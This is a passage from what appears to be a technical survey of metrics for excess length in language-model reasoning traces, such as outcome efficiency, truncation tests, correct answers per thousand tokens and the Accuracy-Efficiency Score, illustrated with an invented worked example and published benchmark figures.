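| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH-500 | 75.4% | 75.4% | 100% |

QwQ-32B-Preview scores similarly under the formula on ASDIV, which contains elementary-school word problems, and on AIME 2024, a difficult competition. On ASDIV, it answered nearly everything correctly but wrote more than half of its text after the first correct answer. On AIME, it got more than half of the questions wrong, and in the other responses most of the text came before the first correct answer. This split between wrong and correct responses is approximate, because the formula counts a response as correct if it contains a correct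 solution, even when its final answer is wrong.

In *THINK-Bench*, Li, Chang and Wu (2025) applied almost the same formula to eleven reasoning models on 1,375 questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the eleven, located the first correct answer. Scores ranged from 37% to 62%. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored lowest and answered 63% of the questions correctly. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 46% and answered 95% correctly. Dividing each score by accuracy removes the effect of errors and reverses the ranking of these two models, giving 59% for the DeepSeek-R1 version and 49% for Qwen3-235B.

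A ratio also doesn't show how many tokens a model generated after reaching the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same efficiency, 50% and 49%, but Li and colleagues counted an average of 497 tokens after the first correct answer for Claude and 1,883 for DeepSeek-R1. A diagnosis should report the number of excess tokens as well as their share.

Chen and colleagues' second metric, process efficiency, measures the share of a response's tokens that go into new approaches. GPT-4o grouped the 13 solutions to 2 + 3 into seven strategies, and only the first solution in each group counts as efficient. Those seven solutions contain 323 of the response's 901 tokens, so its process efficiency is 35.8%. On MATH-500, the averages were 71.2% for QwQ-32B-Preview and 66.2% for DeepSeek-R1.

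Process efficiency ignores correctness, so a response that tried seven different wrong methods once each would score 100%. It also gives full credit for converting 2 and 3 to binary but none for repeating a calculation, even though repeating one can reveal a mistake.

Outcome efficiency also does not measure padding before the first answer. If QwQ-32B-Preview had generated 862 tokens about the meaning of addition and then solved the problem in the last 39, it would have scored 100%.

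### The point where the answer stops changing

Outcome efficiency requires an answer key, and it cannot measure the excess in a response that never reaches the correct answer. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, instead use the model's own final answer as the reference. Their reasoning anchor is the end of the first sentence that contains this answer. The rest of the trace is the "answer-stable tail", and redundancy is the tail's share of the whole trace.

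Finding the sentence where the answer is reached is difficult because the final answer may be a number that also occurs in the question or in an intermediate step. One method accepts a sentence only if it contains a concluding phrase or if the next sentence begins a check. The other uses a language model trained for the task. It picked the right sentence in 66% of 500 manually verified cases, and most of its misses were close. The two methods gave similar averages, although the trained model tended to choose a later sentence on the hardest problems.

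For the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the tail made up 39.8% of correct traces and 42.5% of incorrect ones. The model used a similar share of its text to confirm wrong answers as right ones, so measuring only correct responses would leave out much of the extra text. Some traces also reached the limit of 8,192 tokens before they were finished. On average across four benchmarks, 23% of these unfinished traces already contained the correct answer, so the extra text used up tokens and also kept the model from giving a correct response.

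The answer-stable tail may still contain changes of answer, because the method finds only where the final answer first appears. To see how often the model changed its answer, Chang and colleagues compared the first complete answer in each MATH-500 trace with the final one, and the two matched in 95.78% of cases. But a trace that went from 47 to 41 and back to 47 would also count as a match. To establish stability, an investigator has to extract every answer in the trace and find where the answer last changes.

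*Stop When Reasoning Converges* uses a different cut-off for its figure of 41% to 52%, the first trial answer that matches the final one. Researchers get a trial answer by interrupting the model after a step, so a match can come before the trace states any answer, and therefore before the anchor.

Agreement between trial answers at neighbouring steps is also weak evidence that a model has settled on an answer. The first time a model gave the same trial answer at three consecutive steps, that answer was wrong in 64% of cases, averaged over five models and five benchmarks. In 55% of these failures, the full trace later reached the correct answer.

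### The truncation test

The truncation test of Zhai and colleagues also interrupts the model, but compares its response with the correct answer. It gives the redundancy of a correct trace, 1 − k*/N, where k* is how many of the N steps the model needs. Four reasoning models answered 60 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, three times each. Of the 2,520 traces, 1,880 ended with a correct answer and went through the test:

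1. Split the trace into steps at paragraph breaks and before sentences that open with words such as "So", "Wait" or "Alternatively". Merge any step of fewer than 12 words with the one before it.
2. Keep only the first step, then insert the marker that ends the model's thinking and the beginning of a final answer.
3. Let the model complete the answer in at most 64 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token.
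4. Repeat with the first two steps, the first three, and so on. The first cut that produces the correct answer gives k*.

For traces longer than 30 steps, Zhai and colleagues tested only about 30 evenly spaced cuts.

Average redundancy was between 61% and 93% in the eight combinations of model and benchmark. In six of the eight, the median k* was 1, so the first step was enough for at least half of the correct traces. Redundancy fell as questions got harder, but was still between 46% and 85% at the highest difficulty level of MATH-500.

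These figures are less certain than their narrow confidence intervals suggest. The main result for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 is 69%, but when Zhai and colleagues varied the minimum step length on the same data, they got about 76% every time. That suggests the minimum length makes little difference. However, they describe the 76% as agreeing with their main result and do not explain the seven-point gap.

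The choice of reader makes a bigger difference. With GPT-4o mini as the reader, redundancy was only 31% to 60% across the eight combinations. Style and ability may explain part of the gap, but the prompts also differed. Zhai and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to rely only on the partial reasoning, but gave the reasoning models no such instruction. If GPT-4o mini followed this instruction, it would fail when the partial reasoning lacked the necessary information, even on questions it could have solved unaided.

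Giving both readers the same prompt would remove that difference. Testing each reader without any trace would then show how much of the remaining gap comes from ability. Until someone runs these tests, the model's own result is more relevant to deciding when that model could stop, and the outside reader's result better indicates how much of the solution is written in the trace.

### Lucky guesses and questions that need no reasoning

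The truncation test records the first correct answer and ignores wrong answers at later cuts, so a lucky guess can make most of a trace look redundant. Suppose a question has four options, the trace has 20 steps, and the model guesses independently at each cut until the last step reveals the answer. On average, it first guesses correctly at about the fourth cut. The measured redundancy is therefore about 80%, even though the first 19 steps contained no useful information.

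Real guesses at neighbouring cuts are not independent, and the answers in GSM8K and MATH-500 are mostly numbers or formulas, which are harder to guess. Even so, counting from the first correct answer can only raise the measured redundancy. An investigator can reduce this bias by sampling several answers at each cut and requiring most to be correct at that cut and every later one.

Questions that the model can answer without reasoning are probably a bigger problem. Zhai and colleagues describe two DeepSeek-R1 traces in which the first step was enough for the reader to answer correctly. One has 86 steps and concerns the values of x for which log x² exists. Its first step works out everything needed for the answer, and the other 85 mostly derive it again. The other trace has 141 steps and counts the ways to seat people around a table. Its first step only sets up the calculation, so the reader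 must have done the rest without writing it down, remembered the answer, or guessed it.

The two traces have redundancies of 98.8% and 99.3%, but only the first had reached its answer by the end of step 1. For the second, the test measured what the reader could do without the missing steps.

An average over many questions combines these cases. Suppose a model writes 20 steps for each of 100 questions. It can answer 60 of them without reasoning, so k* is 1 and redundancy is 95%. It needs ten steps for each of the other 40, so redundancy is 50%. The average is 77%, but the model could skip reasoning on the first 60 questions and stop after ten steps on the other 40.

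The test therefore needs a cut at zero steps, which leaves the thinking section empty but keeps the same question, beginning of an answer and 64-token limit. The investigator can then separately report the questions that the model answers reliably at this cut.

The token limit is essential, because a model told not to think may write out its working in the answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* includes a condition in which the prompt tells the model to skip reasoning. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking still wrote about half as many tokens as it did with full reasoning, and it got 91.8% of MATH-500 right, against 94.4% with full reasoning. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B wrote more than twice as many tokens as with full reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 62.8%. Neither result measures how accurate the model is without any written working. That accuracy may be far lower, as Basu and Chakraborty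 found for Kimi-K2.5.

### Distance from the shortest correct trace

Yu, Yu and Wang (2025), in *PREMISE*, measure overthinking without looking for a cut-off point:

overthinking = (L − L*)/L

*PREMISE* also uses the name "outcome efficiency", but for the ratio L*/L, which differs from Chen and colleagues' score. L is the length of a correct trace in tokens, and L* is the length of the shortest correct trace that the model might generate for the same question. Padding anywhere in the trace lowers this ratio, including padding before the first answer.

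L* is unknown in practice, so an investigator has to use the shortest correct trace found so far, and the result depends on the number of attempts. For DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, Zhai and colleagues found that the shorter of two correct traces was on average 11.8% shorter than one chosen at random, and the shortest of three was 16.3% shorter. The truncation test gave 69% for the same model and benchmark. These results are compatible because the shortest of three traces can still contain a lot of text after its answer.

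Chen and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from QwQ-32B-Preview. The shortest correct response averaged 1,051 tokens, against 1,435 for the standard response, in which the model always chose the most probable next token. By this comparison, about 27% of the standard response was excess. But the shortest responses still contained 2.5 solutions on average. Cutting the sampled responses after the first correct solution and keeping the shortest result for each question lowered the average to 681 tokens, which raises the estimate to about 53%.

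As with programs, the measured excess grows when the investigator finds a shorter equivalent, even one that reaches the answer by luck. To rule out luck, the investigator can check whether the model reliably reaches the correct answer when given the text of the shortest trace.

*PREMISE* averages overthinking over all traces but counts incorrect traces as zero, so frequent errors make a model look less wasteful. A model that is right 90% of the time with 50% excess in its correct traces averages 45%, while one that is right half the time with 80% excess in its correct traces averages 40%. Averaging over only the correct traces avoids this.

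### One trace under all four approaches

Suppose a model answers the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5?" with this invented trace of 500 tokens. The correct answer is 47. The last two columns show the answers the model and an outside reader give when the trace stops after each step.

| Step | Content | Tokens | Answer in the text | Model's answer if stopped | Outside reader's answer |
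|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan: add the multiples of 3 and of 5, subtract the multiples of 15 | 50 | None | 47 | 53 |
| 2 | 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 | 100 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| 3 | If "or" excludes numbers divisible by both, the answer is 41 | 50 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | "Or" normally includes them, so the answer is 47 | 50 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| 5 | Check by listing the numbers | 250 | 47 | 47 | 47 |

Suppose also that the shortest correct trace from other attempts has 120 tokens. The measures then give these results:

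| Measure | Cut-off | Excess tokens | Share of trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correct answer in the text | After step 2 | 350 | 70% |
| First appearance of the final answer | After step 2 | 350 | 70% |
| Last change of answer | After step 4 | 250 | 50% |
| First trial answer that matches the final one | After step 1 | 450 | 90% |
| Truncation test, model as reader | After step 1 | 450 | 90% |
| Truncation test, outside reader | After step 2 | 350 | 70% |
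| Distance from the shortest known correct trace | None | 380 | 76% |

Zhai and colleagues' main measure counts steps, not tokens, so it would give 80% instead of 90% with the model as reader. The figures differ because step 5 contains half of the tokens but is only one of the five steps.

The gap between 50% and 70% comes from steps 3 and 4. The model had written the correct answer in step 2 but had not yet settled how to interpret the question. The gap between 70% and 90% comes from step 2, because the model could answer correctly before it wrote out the calculation. If it also answers 47 with no trace, the 90% mainly shows that the question was easy for this model.

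Step 5 is excess under every measure that sets a cut-off, so its 250 tokens are the most cautious estimate of how much the model wrote after reaching its answer. This count doesn't show whether the check was worth making.

### Wrong answers and underthinking

Suppose the trace stops after step 3, so the model answers 41. The response still counts as correct under outcome efficiency because it contains 47, and it scores 150/200, or 75%. The full trace, which ends correctly, scores only 30%. Chang and colleagues' measure shows no redundancy, because 41 first appears at the end. The truncation test and the distance from the shortest trace apply only to correct responses.

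For wrong responses, *PREMISE* defines a separate underthinking score:

underthinking = 1 − k/L

Here L is the length of the wrong trace, and k is the length of an opening from which the model could still have reached the correct answer. If no such opening exists, k equals L and the score is zero. The printed formula uses the shortest such opening. But for almost any question the model can solve, a correct trace could begin with the same first token as the wrong one. In the example, k would be 1 and the score 1 − 1/200, or 99.5%, which gives almost no information about where the trace went wrong.

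*PREMISE* describes the score as measuring "how early the trace deviates irreversibly from a correct path". By that description, the score should be based on the longest opening from which the model could still recover. If the model could recover up to token 50 of a 200-token trace but not later, the score would be 75%.

This version also has a problem, because the definition requires only that some correct continuation exists. In the example, the original 500-token trace begins with the same 200 tokens and ends correctly. The longest recoverable opening is therefore the whole wrong trace, and the score is zero. Since a model can correct an error at almost any point, many wrong traces would score close to zero.

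Requiring a minimum share of continuations to be correct makes the definition stricter. Suppose 95% of continuations are correct after step 2 and 60% after step 3. With a minimum of 80%, the longest recoverable opening has 150 tokens, and the score is 1 − 150/200, or 25%. The score depends on the minimum, so a report should state which minimum it used.

Even the stricter score can miss a model that stops too soon. If a trace is on course for the correct answer but ends with a guess, the model could have recovered almost until the end, so the score is close to zero. A high score identifies a trace that went wrong early and continued for a long time, which is closer to excess length than to a lack of thinking. To detect premature stopping, the investigator can let the model continue from the end of the wrong trace. In the example, 60% of those continuations reach 47, so the model would have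 done better to keep going.

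## Scoring accuracy against token use

Some developers hide their models' traces, so investigators can't see where a trace reached its answer. These developers generally still report how many tokens the model generated. Investigators can combine those counts with the number of correct answers to score and compare models, effort settings or stages of training. The scores can suggest that a model writes too much, but they can't show which tokens are unnecessary.

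### Correct answers per thousand tokens

Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the simplest score of this kind:

correct answers per thousand tokens = 1000 × correct answers / total tokens generated

The formula divides total correct answers by total tokens, so it shows how many correct answers a model produces for a given number of tokens. Averaging a separate ratio for each question doesn't show this, because a few short, lucky answers can dominate the average. Suppose a model answers ten questions correctly, nine with 2,000 tokens each and one with a 20-token guess. It generated 18,020 tokens in total, so the formula gives 0.55 correct answers per thousand tokens. The guess alone has a ratio of 50, which raises the average of the ten ratios to 5.45.

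A low score can have several causes. The model may run into the token limit before it answers, finish with a wrong answer, or answer correctly at great length. Kaiser and colleagues separate these by splitting accuracy into two factors:

score = 1000 × (share of responses finished) × (share of finished responses that are correct) / (mean tokens per response)

In the CogniLoad test, a model follows the changing attributes of several people through as many as 250 statements and then answers a question about one of them. Ranking 25 models by accuracy and by tokens per correct answer gave different orders, with a rank correlation of 0.63. GPT-5 was more accurate than o3 (92% against 89%) but used more tokens (6,897 against 5,869), so its efficiency score was lower (0.134 against 0.153).

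The split is more informative for two models with nearly the same accuracy:

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Effect on o4-mini's relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses finished | 98% | 77% | × 1.27 |
| Finished responses correct | 78% | 97% | × 0.80 |
| Mean tokens | 6,232 | 14,416 | × 2.31 |
| Correct per thousand tokens | 0.123 | 0.052 | × 2.36 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost always right when it finished a response. Kaiser and colleagues attribute its low score mainly to unfinished responses, but length is the larger factor in their figures. The two factors overlap because responses that hit the limit are also very long. The limit was 32,768 tokens including the question, so the unfinished 23% of responses could account for up to half of Gemini's tokens. Even if they did, its finished responses would average about 8,900 tokens, well above o4-mini's mean. Raising the limit would probably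 increase Gemini's accuracy but would not make it concise.

Some questions also require more writing than others, so Kaiser and colleagues divide each response's tokens by a measure of the work in the question, such as the number of conditions and updates in a CogniLoad problem. Model averages ranged from 14 to 127 tokens per unit of work. MiMo-7B-RL had the lowest average but answered only 6% of the questions correctly, so a low average does not show good reasoning. For tests without a natural unit of work, the researchers use the length of a correct response from the most efficient model that solved the question.

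Models that use tokens efficiently on one test seem to do so on others. For 14 models tested on CogniLoad, school-level word problems, logical proofs and logic puzzles, the median rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.64 for correct answers per thousand tokens and 0.34 for accuracy. With so few models, the uncertainty is large, and for one pair of tests the accuracy rankings agreed more closely than the efficiency rankings.

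Token counts are also an imperfect measure of the time and computation a model uses. A token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, and Kaiser and colleagues found that rankings by elapsed time or processor hours could differ from rankings by tokens.

The score's main weakness is that it favours short, inaccurate responses. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (Feng, Ma and Wang, 2025) lists results for many methods on GSM8K. With one of them, Coconut, the small model GPT-2 does much of its reasoning in internal states instead of words. It answered 34.1% of the questions correctly with 8 tokens each, or 43 correct answers per thousand tokens. Few users would choose it over QwQ-32B trained with a method called CoT-Valve, which answered 95.4% correctly with 289 tokens each, or 3.3 per thousand.

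Squaring the accuracy before dividing gives accuracy more weight. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) includes this version in its survey of metrics. GPT-2 still scores higher, but the gap narrows to 14.5 against 3.1.

### Average and marginal return

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, using 1,000 tokens per question. At a higher effort setting, it answers 92% correctly, using 4,000 tokens per question. Its score falls from 0.8 correct answers per thousand tokens to 0.23.

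The score had to drop, because keeping it at 0.8 with 4,000 tokens would require an accuracy of 320%. Accuracy per token falls whenever the extra tokens add less accuracy, on average, than the earlier ones did, and they almost always add less when the model already answers most questions correctly. The drop therefore can't show whether the extra 12 percentage points justified the additional tokens.

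The marginal return is more useful for that decision. The model gives 0.12 more correct answers per question for 3,000 more tokens, or 0.04 per thousand, so each additional correct answer takes 25,000 tokens. At $10 per million tokens, that costs 25 cents, which may be worth paying for a difficult engineering calculation but not for a trivia quiz.

Some researchers report both figures. *CoT2-Meta* (2026) gives accuracy per thousand tokens alongside the number of extra tokens needed to gain one percentage point over a simple baseline. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, propose a "Token Economy Score" for deciding whether to turn reasoning on:

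score = gain in accuracy, in percentage points / (tokens with reasoning / tokens without)

In the example, using the lower setting as the baseline gives 12/4 = 3. Wani and colleagues consider any value above 1 efficient but describe this threshold as a convention that users can adjust.

The score depends heavily on the baseline's length. If the baseline used 100 tokens and the higher setting 3,100, the 3,000 extra tokens would still add 12 points, but the score would be 12/31, or 0.39. The marginal return would remain 0.04 per thousand tokens. Wani and colleagues' score therefore measures the accuracy gained from a proportional increase in tokens, not from each additional token.

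Across seven benchmarks, they found the highest average scores on competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and low scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. They attribute this to the structure of the tasks, since more thinking can't reliably recover a fact the model doesn't know. They also compared effort settings within the same model. Their published figures imply these increases in tokens:

| Model | Benchmark | Change of setting | Tokens multiplied by about | Change in accuracy (points) |
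|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025 | Medium to extra high | 2.3 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU-Pro | Medium to extra high | 5.9 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | LiveCodeBench | Medium to extra high | 3.3 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | High to maximum | 1.6 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond | High to maximum | 2.7 | −1.7 |

Wani and colleagues interpret the two declines as overthinking. That is possible, but GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a 1.7-point decline is about three questions and could easily be chance in a single run. The evidence that the extra tokens helped little is stronger than the evidence that they did harm.

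### Accuracy-against-token curves

Two settings give only one marginal return, which may hide a large change between them. Suppose the model in the example also has a middle setting, with 90% accuracy at 2,000 tokens. The first extra thousand tokens add 0.10 correct answers, and the next two thousand add only 0.01 per thousand. The figure of 0.04 is the average over all three thousand.

Plotting accuracy at several levels of token use gives a curve whose slope is the marginal return on additional tokens. A long flat section suggests that the extra tokens are unnecessary, at least for that model and set of questions. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) plots such curves for six models, with token limits starting at 1,000. Without a tight limit, the models averaged between 4,844 tokens (Gemini 3 Flash) and 18,099 (Qwen 3.6 Plus). Tighter limits reduced accuracy substantially,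 though models that normally wrote less tended to lose less accuracy.

The shape of such a curve depends on how the investigator applies the token limit. If unfinished responses are marked wrong, the curve mostly shows how many responses had ended by the limit. The model might have answered correctly if it had been forced to answer at that point, or told about the limit at the start. Marking unfinished responses wrong therefore tends to make the removed tokens look more valuable than they were.

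The horizontal axis should show the tokens the model used, not the tokens it was allowed. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.74 points. Increasing the reasoning budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens then added only 0.48 to 2.10 points across four model families. This small gain doesn't establish that returns diminish sharply, because the models used an average of only 590 to 1,611 reasoning tokens, or 7% to 20% of the larger budget. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how accuracy would change if the models used several thousand more.

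A curve also lets an investigator compare methods at equal accuracy, without deciding how many tokens a correct answer is worth. If another method reaches 92% with 2,500 tokens where the example model needs 4,000, then 1,500 tokens per question were avoidable at that accuracy. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that further training shortened the responses of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to the AIME 2025 questions by 50.2%, while accuracy rose from 37.3% to 38.4%. About half of the original length was therefore unnecessary for that level of accuracy, although the retrained model may have reached it by different reasoning. Two models with the same accuracy can also solve different questions, so an investigator should compare their answers question by question.

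Genetic programmers use the same idea to control bloat. Lissovoi and Oliveto describe systems that choose the smaller of two programs when their fitness is equal. Other systems treat size and fitness as separate objectives and keep a program unless another is at least as good on both and better on one. Plotting the surviving programs by size and fitness gives the equivalent of an accuracy-against-token curve.

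### The Accuracy-Efficiency Score

Papers on shortening traces often combine accuracy and length into one number. The most common is the Accuracy-Efficiency Score, which Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *O1-Pruner*, introduced to compare a model before and after training:

- if accuracy rises or stays the same: score = ΔL + 3 × ΔA
- if accuracy falls: score = ΔL − 5 × |ΔA|

ΔL is the reduction in length as a share of the original length, and ΔA is the change in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy. The default weights are 1 for length, 3 for a gain in accuracy and 5 for a loss. A model that loses 1% of its accuracy therefore has to shorten its outputs by 5% to break even. Later work, including *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026), uses the same weights.

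Luo and colleagues trained Marco-o1-7B to write shorter solutions. Across three mathematics tests, its average response length fell from 932 tokens to 554 and its average accuracy rose from 73.4% to 76.8%. ΔL is 0.406 and ΔA is 0.046, so the score is 0.406 + 3 × 0.046, or about 0.55.

Some of their other scores don't match the formula. When a prompt asked the model to solve each problem as quickly as possible, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.2% to 81.7% and its length from 530 tokens to 447. The formula gives 0.157 − 5 × 0.084, or −0.26, but the published score is 0.41, which results from adding three times the relative accuracy loss instead of subtracting five times it. The published score makes the prompt look almost as good as the training method, which scored 0.43 on that test. Comparisons with new methods should use scores recalculated from the accuracy and length.

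The score also depends on which model is the baseline. In the worked example, with the short setting as the baseline, the long setting has ΔL = −3 and ΔA = 0.15, so it scores −2.55. With the long setting as the baseline, the short setting scores 0.75 − 5 × 0.13, or about +0.10. Both results favour the short setting, but the second only slightly. The margins differ mainly because a response can grow by any percentage but can't shrink by more than 100%.

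*EffiReason-Bench* (2025) criticises the score for switching between two formulas and relying on weights chosen by hand. It proposes a smooth alternative in which shorter responses can't fully compensate for lower accuracy, and accuracy counts for more when the baseline is already accurate. This removes the jump in weights but still requires a judgment about how heavily to weight accuracy. Reporting accuracy and length separately leaves that judgment to the reader.

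### Overthinking scores

Pu, Saxon and colleagues (2025), in *THOUGHTTERMINATOR*, measure excess directly in tokens. They have several models answer each question many times and calculate two scores:

- global overthinking = the model's mean length minus the shortest correct response from any model, averaged over questions
- local overthinking = the model's longest response minus its shortest, averaged over questions

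Suppose a model answers a question three times, using 400, 900 and 1,100 tokens, and the shortest correct response from any model uses 150. The model's global score for that question is its mean of 800 minus 150, or 650. Its local score is its longest answer minus its shortest, or 700.

The local score measures inconsistency in length more than excess length. A model that always wrote 5,000 tokens would have a local score of zero and a global score of 4,850. The local score also tends to rise with the number of attempts, because more attempts are likely to include a more extreme one. One lucky guess by any model can set the minimum used in the global score, a weakness shared by other comparisons with the shortest correct trace.

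Pu and colleagues found global overthinking scores of 11,248 tokens for QwQ-32B and 187 for Gemma 2 27B, a conventional model. To reduce overthinking, they interrupted the models at regular intervals with messages about how many tokens remained, and forced an answer at a deadline. QwQ-32B's global score fell by 91% and its local score by 98%, but its accuracy also fell, from 94% to 80%. At least some of the tokens that the two scores had counted as waste had therefore helped it answer correctly, so a lower score is an improvement only if accuracy holds up. By contrast, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 50% to 80% as its global score fell by 79%.

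### The growth ratio during training

The bloat ratio from genetic programming, which divides relative growth by relative improvement, also works on these figures. In the worked example, length grows from 1,000 tokens to 4,000, a relative growth of 3. Error falls from 20% to 8%, a relative improvement of 0.6, so the ratio is 3/0.6 = 5. Measured by accuracy, which rises from 80% to 92%, the relative improvement is 0.15 and the ratio is 20. Error is closer to the fitness used in the original formula, but either measure is usable if the investigator states which one they used.

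The Accuracy-Efficiency Score uses the same two quantities as the growth ratio but subtracts them instead of dividing. When a model's responses get longer and more accurate, the score is three times the relative gain in accuracy minus the relative growth in length, so it is negative whenever the growth ratio, measured on accuracy, exceeds 3. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reports negative scores for two models trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, because longer responses outweighed their gains in accuracy. Their growth ratios must have been above 3. This threshold can't serve as a test for bloat, because the extra tokens in the worked example may still be worth using even though its ratio is 20.

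The ratio is better suited to training than to a choice between effort settings, because training produces a series of models much as evolution produces a series of populations. An investigator can calculate it from checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

1. Save checkpoints at regular intervals, including one before training starts.
2. Have each checkpoint answer the same questions several times, using questions that were not part of the training and keeping the prompt, sampling settings and token limit fixed.
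3. Record the mean length of all responses, the error rate and the share of responses that hit the limit.
4. Calculate growth, improvement and their ratio from the start of training, and again between neighbouring checkpoints.

Fixed questions matter because the questions in a training log change from batch to batch, and harder ones tend to produce longer responses. If the three settings in the example were checkpoints, the ratio would be 2 for the first interval and 5 for the second when measured on error, and 8 and 45 when measured on accuracy. The return seems to decline less when measured on error because going from 10% to 8% error removes a fifth of the remaining errors but adds only two points of accuracy.

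Luo and colleagues' training run reports both length and accuracy. They collected 16 solutions from Marco-o1-7B for each of 5,000 problems and trained the model on them with a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded short, correct solutions. The published averages before and after training give:

| | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 932 tokens | 554 tokens | −0.41 (growth) |
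| Error | 26.6% | 23.2% | 0.13 (improvement) |
| Accuracy | 73.4% | 76.8% | 0.05 (improvement) |

The growth ratio is −3.2 measured on error and −8.8 measured on accuracy. Both values are negative because the responses became shorter and more accurate. Two checkpoints are too few to show whether accuracy peaked earlier or whether most of the shortening came at the beginning.

Length and errors can also rise together. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning with additional reinforcement learning. On CogniLoad, Kaiser and colleagues measured 51% accuracy with 12,013 tokens for Phi-4-reasoning and 46% with 15,046 tokens for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Length grew by 25% and the error rate by 10%, from 49% to 54%, so the ratio measured on error is again negative, at −2.5.

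Accuracy was lower because fewer responses finished. Both models were right in 58% of the responses they finished, but the share they finished fell from 88% to 79% because the added length pushed more responses past the limit. With a higher limit, the two models might have been equally accurate, and the ratio would then have been undefined.

### Program and trace measures side by side

Most program measures test for removable parts in a single program, while token scores compare averages over many responses. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found that token counts mainly tracked puzzle difficulty and were a poor proxy for reasoning quality. The growth ratio is the only measure in the table that applies to both fields in nearly the same form.

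| Measure | Unit | Baseline | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Programs** | | | | |
| Bloat ratio | Relative growth per unit of relative improvement | Initial population | Growth that outpaces fitness gain | Which code is idle |
| Tracing back from the output | Instructions | Full program | Code with no connection to the output | Connected code that changes nothing |
| Branch comparison (Banzhaf and Bakurov) | Nodes | Branch outputs on the training data | Branches with a shorter equivalent in the same tree | Shorter forms that the tree doesn't contain |
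| Deletion tests | Nodes, instructions or edits | Score of the original program | Parts whose removal does no harm on the tests | Parts that can be removed only together; effects on untested inputs |
| Functional complexity | Change in slope | Other programs on the same data | Irregular functions | Idle code |
| **Traces and models** | | | | |
| Outcome efficiency | Share of tokens | First correct answer | Text after that answer | Padding before it; the value of checks |
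| Truncation test | Share of steps | Shortest opening that gives the correct answer | Steps the model can answer without | Lucky guesses; questions that need no reasoning |
| Correct answers per thousand tokens | Correct answers per thousand tokens | Other models on the same questions | Models that use many tokens per correct answer | Whether additional accuracy is worth its cost |
| Marginal return | Correct answers per thousand extra tokens | Shorter setting of the same model | Extra tokens that add little accuracy | Excess already present at the shorter setting |
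| Accuracy-Efficiency Score | Weighted sum of relative changes | Model before training | Shorter responses without a large loss of accuracy | Whether the weights suit the user |
| Global overthinking score | Tokens | Shortest correct response from any model | Long responses to questions with a short solution | Whether this model needs the extra tokens |
| Growth ratio | Relative growth per unit of relative improvement | Model before training | Length that grows faster than errors fall | Excess already present before training |

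## Deleting and corrupting steps in a reasoning trace

To find which steps a model could have left out, an investigator can edit a finished trace, have a model answer from the edited version, and see whether the answer changes. The usual edits are deleting one step, keeping only part of the trace, and inserting an error. Scores based on accuracy and token counts can't identify the unnecessary steps.

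In the invented five-step trace from the section on counting tokens, step 1 is a plan, step 2 calculates the correct answer (47), step 3 raises 41 as an alternative, step 4 returns to 47, and step 5 checks 47 by listing the numbers.

### Cutting the trace into steps

Researchers don't agree on what counts as a step. *TRACES* (2026) describes several ways to divide a trace into steps: by token, sentence, or paragraph, at special markers or changes in the model's uncertainty, or by asking a language model to do it. Sentences are often too short for mathematics, where one step of an argument can take several.

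Most researchers split reasoning traces into steps at blank lines, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). Reasoning models produce blank lines without being prompted, so the rule is easy to apply and gives the same result every time. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that few studies have tested the rule directly, although human labelling of a large set of mathematical solutions suggests that paragraphs often match subgoals.

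A language model could split a trace at more meaningful points, but *Reasoning Jury* warns that it may split the same trace differently each time or alter the wording. The segmentation prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) therefore requires that the pieces, joined in order, reproduce the original text exactly, which a simple program can check.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) limits computation by merging neighbouring steps until a trace has no more than 100. A trace of 140 steps becomes 60 single steps and 40 pairs, and the test then treats each pair as one step even if the two steps do different things.

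Where the trace is split into steps affects the result because it determines how much text each deletion removes. Steps 2, 4 and 5 of the example all state 47, so deleting any one of them leaves the answer in the trace twice. If the model had written the whole trace as one paragraph, deleting that step would leave nothing. The share of necessary steps could then be 0% or 100% for the same words, depending on the split. Longer traces also lower the share, since one necessary step is 10% of a ten-step trace but 1% of a hundred-step trace.

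A report should state the rule used to split traces into steps and the average number of steps per trace, and repeat the test with longer steps. Zhai and colleagues got stable results when they varied the minimum step length, but they checked this only for the truncation test, so their deletion results could still depend on that length.

### Deleting one step at a time

Leave-one-out ablation is the one-at-a-time deletion that Zhai and colleagues used to test necessity. Across their four models, deletions made the answer wrong this often:

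| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 698 (0%) | 62 of 743 (8.3%) |
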